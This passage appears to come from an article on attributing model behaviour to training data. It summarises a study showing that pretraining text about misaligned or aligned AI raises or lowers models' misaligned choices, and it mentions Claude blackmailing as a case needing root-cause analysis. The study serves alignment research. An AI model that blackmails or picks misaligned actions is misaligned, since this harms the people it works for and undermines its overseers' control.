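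Finally, the effect of an example can depend on a different stage of training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different versions of the same text, then asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action:

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
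| Stories and articles about misaligned AI added | 51% |
| Stories and articles about aligned AI added | 9% |

This is more direct evidence than Anthropic's that text about AI affects how a model behaves, because the researchers removed the suspected cause and trained again. The added documents described situations like those in the questions, but adding aligned ones reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% even on questions with no matching documents.

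All the models then had the same further training in helpfulness and safety, after which the model pretrained on more text about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. An attribution computed after pretraining could therefore identify the right documents but be wrong about whether they make the finished model better or worse.

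If Claude's blackmail depended on both the stories in its pretraining data and the gap in its safety training, changing either might have prevented it. Neither caused the other, so both would be root causes under the definition in *Probability of Root Cause*, as long as the list of variables doesn't include a cause of either.
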